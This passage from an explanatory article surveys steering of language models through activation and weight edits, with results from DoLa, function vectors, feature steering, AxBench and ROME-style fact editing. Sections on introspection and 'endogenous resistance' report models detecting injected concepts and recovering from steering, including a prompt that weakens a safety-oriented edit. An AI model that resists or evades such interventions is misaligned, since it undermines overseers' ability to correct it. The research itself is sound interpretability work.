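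DoLa relies on correct answers becoming more probable relative to incorrect ones through the layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

The other two methods do edit activations. Both try to use a single vector in place of the examples in a prompt, such as English words paired with their French translations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the activation. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without any. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations. They searched every layer and, for function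 vectors, tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and between 2 and 1,024 attention heads. Many models still showed no improvement, and some got worse. Large models can be unreliable too, and their examples include Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

Beaglehole and colleagues seem to contradict this in their 2026 *Science* paper, where they reported that larger models were more steerable. Both findings can be true, because they concern different methods and different kinds of success. Beaglehole and colleagues steered towards fears, moods, personas and similar themes, using vectors fitted separately to each model. A larger model may be better at playing a persona once a vector has steered it towards one. DoLa, function vectors and task vectors each rely on a particular account of how models work internally, and their tests have a definite right answer. If that account is wrong for a family of models, using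 a larger model from the same family won't help.

Tan and colleagues found that the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, even though results varied widely between individual prompts. There is little evidence on how model size affects concept swaps, and it is mixed. Anthropic's larger models did better than its smallest on two-hop questions, but in tests by Gong and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters did worse than one with 8 billion. It is reasonable to expect a larger model to follow a persona vector more readily, but not to assume the same for concept swaps.

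### Features that depend on the setting

Sparse autoencoder features have similar problems. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's feature steering results using publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They could find features and steer with them, but the effects were sensitive to the layer, steering strength and context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

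Part of the difficulty comes from how features are named. Usually, a second language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. Ronge and colleagues point out that this description is based only on when the feature is active, not on how it affects the output. Training also doesn't limit how similar two features can be. They adopt a stricter working definition, in which a feature represents a concept only if it reliably activates on that concept and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Under this definition, a feature would need to pass an editing test before being labelled "goat".

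Their study shows that feature steering can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often. It covers a single small model, while Anthropic's original work used a much larger production model and an autoencoder with about 34 million features. Deng and colleagues also got very good results with groups of features for countries, so careful selection can make a large difference. Success with one well-chosen feature is little evidence that another will work.

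### What to report

A useful report of a goat-to-cat edit would give separate results for each type of question. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type of task | Successes | Rate and 95% interval | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | 36 of 40 | 90% (77–96) | 1 |
| Give a fact about it | 28 of 40 | 70% (55–82) | 3 |
| Continue a description | 2 of 40 | 5% (1–17) | 18 |

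The overall success rate would be 55 percent, which describes none of the three. Each row should also come with the unedited model's accuracy.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which Anthropic's researchers also use for several of their results. For a success rate p in n trials, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Anthropic's two-hop results, this formula gives intervals of 56 to 81 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 40 to 67 percent for Haiku 4.5, which overlap. With only eight passages, as in the language experiment, even a perfect score would give an interval of 68 to 100 percent. The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If many trials share the same vector, such as the one for goats, resampling whole animals gives a better estimate of the uncertainty than resampling single prompts.

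A prompt counts as a reversal if the edit lowers the cat answer's score minus the goat answer's score, which is the wrong direction. The last row has 18 reversals out of 40, close to the half expected by chance, so the edit may have had no effect on that task. Counting only changes larger than those from a random edit of the same size would separate real reversals from noise.

All of these figures should come from held-out prompts, meaning prompts that were not used to build the vector or to choose the layers and strength. Tan and colleagues computed the vector on 40 percent of each dataset, chose the layer on 10 percent and tested on the remaining 50 percent. For concept edits, it is best to hold out whole phrasings as well. If "The unnamed animal eats mostly" appears in both the practice set and the test set with different animals, a good result may show only that the settings work for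 that sentence.

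## Side effects, and how prompting and weight editing compare

Held-out prompts show whether an edit works on new questions about the animal, but not what else it changes. An edit that turns "grass" into "meat" might also make the model mention cats in a recipe, write clumsy sentences or give wrong answers about other farm animals.

### How related concepts move

As happened with Germany in one France-to-China swap, an edit can also affect concepts that overlap with the ones it exchanges. Suppose a later layer reads "sheep" as the inner product of the activation with a vector s. A swap changes that reading by

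change = α(c_goat − c_cat)(s · v_cat − s · v_goat)

The swap in the earlier worked example moved 2.5 units. If s has an inner product of 0.6 with "goat" and 0.3 with "cat", the reading for "sheep" falls by 0.75. Adding 2.5 units of "cat" without removing any "goat" would raise the reading by 0.75. If s had the same inner product with both, the swap wouldn't change the reading.

Before running the edit, a researcher can calculate the inner product of v_cat − v_goat with the vector for each word in the vocabulary. The edit most directly promotes the words with the largest inner products. "Kitten" and "pet" would be expected near the top of that list, but "meat" would suggest that the edit inserts the answer. The list covers only direct overlap, and later layers can spread the change further.

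*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly proposes that correlations between a model's representations of different facts cause the side effects of editing its weights.

### Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama

Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's May 2024 public demo of its Golden Gate Bridge feature, is the best-known case of a concept appearing where it doesn't belong. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) reports that the model sometimes answered as if it were the bridge, and that Anthropic shut the demo down after 24 hours. Because Anthropic deliberately made the model fixate on the bridge, the demo is evidence of how much one feature can dominate a conversation, but it doesn't show how well the model could still write.

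Louapre of Hugging Face tried to do the same with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and also measured the quality of the writing. He took an Eiffel Tower direction from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15 of 32 and added it at different strengths.

| Strength α | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Ordinary answers that didn't mention the tower |
| 5 to 10 | More mentions of the tower, but less fluent and less relevant answers |
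| Above 10 | Mostly repetitive text such as "E E E E E", with fewer mentions of the tower |

The best steering strength was 8.5, about half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Even this was a compromise, because the same strength had different effects on different prompts. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

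Louapre then tested the setting on 400 prompts. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). He combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

The edited model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score was 0.44. An unedited model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67, with a fluency of 1.55.

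The harmonic mean of the three averages is about 1.0, so the 0.44 is presumably an average of per-answer scores. If so, at least 56 percent of the edited answers had at least one zero rating, because an answer without one scores at least 1. The three averages don't show this. Many answers either left out the tower or mentioned it in incoherent text.

A feedback loop may cause part of the trouble. Once the model has written about the tower, its own text activates the feature, and the edit adds to that activation. Clamping the feature to a fixed value avoids this, and in Louapre's test it increased mentions of the tower without making the answers worse. Penalising repeated tokens and sampling less randomly also improved fluency. Editing eight features across four layers worked only slightly better than editing one.

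Anthropic reported holding features at 5 to 10 times their highest observed activation, but Louapre's best setting was less than twice the maximum for his feature. Settings above about four times that maximum almost always produced gibberish. He doesn't know why Claude could be steered so much more strongly.

### How to measure side effects

The simplest check for side effects is to ask the model unrelated questions with and without the edit. Counting the answers that changed is better than comparing accuracy scores, because an edit that breaks ten answers and fixes ten others leaves the score unchanged.

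Fluency ratings from a second model are useful but coarse, and each one costs another model call. Louapre also used a measure that needs no judge:

repetition = 1 − (different three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)

The text "the goat the goat the goat" has four three-word sequences but only two different ones, so its repetition is 0.5. (Louapre counted tokens, which are the same as words in this example.) This measure correlated at −0.9 with the fluency ratings, and in short answers a value above 0.2 usually meant a visible problem.

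He also measured surprise, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the unedited model gives to each token the edited model generated. Surprise rose as fluency fell (a correlation of −0.67), but it also rose with mentions of the tower (0.57), so it can't separate damage from the intended change.

For that, one needs text on which the edit should do nothing. The researcher takes existing passages about, say, tractors and tax law, runs both versions of the model over the same tokens, and compares their predictions at every position with the KL divergence:

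KL = sum over tokens of p_clean × log(p_clean / p_edited)

If the clean run gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the edited run gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.025. Averaging over all positions can hide severe damage at a few of them, so the highest values matter too. A random edit of the same size gives a useful comparison. A goat-to-cat swap also turns cats into goats, so passages about cats are not neutral text for testing it.

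### Whether models notice an edit

The model might also notice the edit. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector for a word such as "dust" to the activations. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought and named it correctly, did both before using the word elsewhere, and wrote coherently.

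Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

The model usually didn't report weak edits, and when an edit was strong, the injected concept dominated its answer. With "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm, so a denial is poor evidence that an edit had no effect.

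Models seem better at noticing that something is wrong than at identifying what it is. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the range across layers as a percentage of coherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6 to 53.9 | 1.3 to 13.9 |
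| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7 | 0.7 to 12.9 |

"Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses, regardless of which concept was injected. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

Some reports of detection probably don't reflect actual detection. At one of the better settings, the edit made Qwen agree in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect at these settings, because the model reported its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

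Training and prompting also strongly affect these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8 percent of injections at a low strength. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised this to 63.8 percent and raised false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. The version without post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) claimed to detect a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), adding a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

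In most of these tests the model knew what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. The edits also added a concept unrelated to the conversation. A goat-to-cat swap replaces one animal with another, so I expect it to be harder to notice, but these experiments didn't test swaps.

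### Models that recover partway through an answer

A steered model sometimes returns to its task even when it isn't asked about its own state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated features. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

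In one case, with the edit active throughout, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4 percent of its answers and improved about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. The four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude answers that returned to the topic without comment.

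The model can restart an off-topic answer without detecting the steering, because it can read what it has just written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the off-topic opening of an answer, it restarted more often (7 to 13.5 percent, against 2 to 3 percent with steering). About 95 percent of those restarts led to a better answer, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore mainly made it harder for the model to recover.

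It is less clear why the model improves after the restart. While still being steered, it scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a clean opening on the right topic, and 54.5 after its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that having on-topic text to continue explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to the edit, or just from the words of the correction being a stronger reminder of the task. The 54.5 may also be too high, since it comes from answers the researchers selected because they improved.

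Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 percent. So a prompt can weaken an edit, including one meant to make a model safer. In the goat test, the model can't recover within a one-word answer, but it can in a longer one, so it would be useful to count how many longer answers start out about a cat and end up about a goat.

### Prompting as the baseline

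A user who only needs answers about a cat can write "Treat the animal as a cat" in the prompt. Prompting is simple, and few methods are better at controlling what a model writes about.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and several kinds of steering on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, with up to 144 training examples per concept. For every concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. A judge model gave three ratings from 0 to 2, and Louapre later adopted both the ratings and the way of combining them. For the prompting method, another language model wrote one prompt per concept.

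| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On average, prompting beat every other method Wu and colleagues tested, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. LoReFT, which edits activations but which they class as fine-tuning, nearly tied with prompting on the smaller model, so the results don't fully count against editing activations. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Training a vector doesn't guarantee good steering, since another trained vector averaged only 0.03.

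The order was different for detecting concepts in text. The mean difference vector came first with a score of 0.942, ahead of prompting at 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The autoencoder's low score is partly due to its labels. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written feature descriptions, which often name particular words and miss broader ideas. Louapre's hand-picked Eiffel Tower feature scored higher, at 0.44, and his adjustments improved on that, though he used a different model, concept and judge. His result suggests that AxBench understates what a well-chosen feature can do, but it doesn't justify choosing the feature over a prompt, because prompting still scored much higher.

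As with the dog-to-cat switch, these scores don't test whether the facts in an answer have changed to match the new concept.

### Changing a stored fact in the weights

Weight editing makes a lasting change. The standard early method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one weight matrix W inside a multi-layer perceptron as a memory that turns a key into a value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps. To make a model believe that goats eat meat, one would:

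1. Run the model on a sentence about goats and record the input to W at the last token of the subject, "goats". This is the key, k*.
2. Search for an output v* that makes the model answer "meat". Gradient descent does this by adjusting v* in small steps.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

The simplest Δ that works is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / |k*|²

This formula also shows how side effects arise. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) times (k* · k) / |k*|². If that last factor is 0.5 for "sheep", the output for "sheep" gets half of the change meant for goats. Overlapping directions are a problem here too, but the change stays in the model for every later prompt.

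An edit should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the new fact. If an edit gives Prince a different sibling, the model's answer about the sibling's profession should change, but its answer about Prince's mother should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. *SUIT* (2025) reports accuracy for three newer weight-editing methods on 100 of the benchmark's edits. The examples about Prince in the table are partly from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026).

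| Question after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name)? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is Prince's mother? (should not change) | 60% | 50% | 22% |

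AlphaEdit and SUIT always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the person, and never when it only described him. This fits how such methods work, because they attach the new fact to a key that the model computes when it reads the subject's name, and a description may not produce that key at the right place. All three methods scored exactly zero on the descriptions, which is suspicious enough that I would want to see how many such questions there were. But the result agrees with *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which reports that edited models did worst on two-step questions in the original benchmark. Some studies, such as *ChainEdit* (2025), combine the two types of two-step question into one score. For AlphaEdit, that would turn 48 and 0 percent into roughly 24 percent and hide the complete failure on one type.

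ROME's edits work in one direction, which explains the third row. Changing the landmark that a model associates with Seattle doesn't change the city it associates with the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

Newer methods do better on chains of facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested one on 200 sets of questions with Llama 3 8B. It beat the strongest earlier method by a relative 6.3 percent on two-step questions and 15.8 percent on four-step ones. However, the researchers gave every method the other changed facts in the chain, so the results don't show whether one edit spreads by itself. An answer also counted as correct if it was more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both.

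In the original RippleEdits tests, the best results came from a simple in-context method that states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Prompting was also a strong competitor on topics.

### When to edit activations anyway

The three approaches change different things, as the goat example shows. These are the answers one would expect if each worked perfectly.

| Question | Prompt: "Treat the animal as a cat" | Weight edit: goats eat meat | Swap: goat to cat |
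|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed animal eats mostly | meat | meat | meat |
| The unnamed animal has young called | kittens | kids | kittens |
| In a new conversation, goats eat mostly | grass | meat | grass |

The weight-edited model answers "kids" because the edit changes the goat's diet, but the animal is still a goat. Weight editing is the right choice for a fact that should stay changed, provided that someone tests the related facts. For a topic, a tone or a role, a prompt takes less work and usually produces better text.

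The prompt and the swap give the same answers in the table, but only the swap tests what a representation does. With the word "cat" in the prompt, the model can reach the new answers by any route, including one that doesn't use its identification of the goat. The swap doesn't change the text, so any change in the answer must come from the edited direction.

Some changes also can't be made with any prompt. An instruction to ignore a concept, for example, has to name it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which models were told to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept almost never appeared in the lens readings when there was no instruction, but it appeared more often when models were told to ignore it. Lindsey found the same with instructions not to think about a word. Subtracting the concept's vector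 avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't have to mention the concept.

An edit can also change one step of a calculation. Anthropic's researchers replaced the intermediate result 21 with 63 without changing the numbers in the question. A prompt could state a different sum, but it couldn't make the model add 4 and 17, get 63 and use that result in the rest of the calculation.
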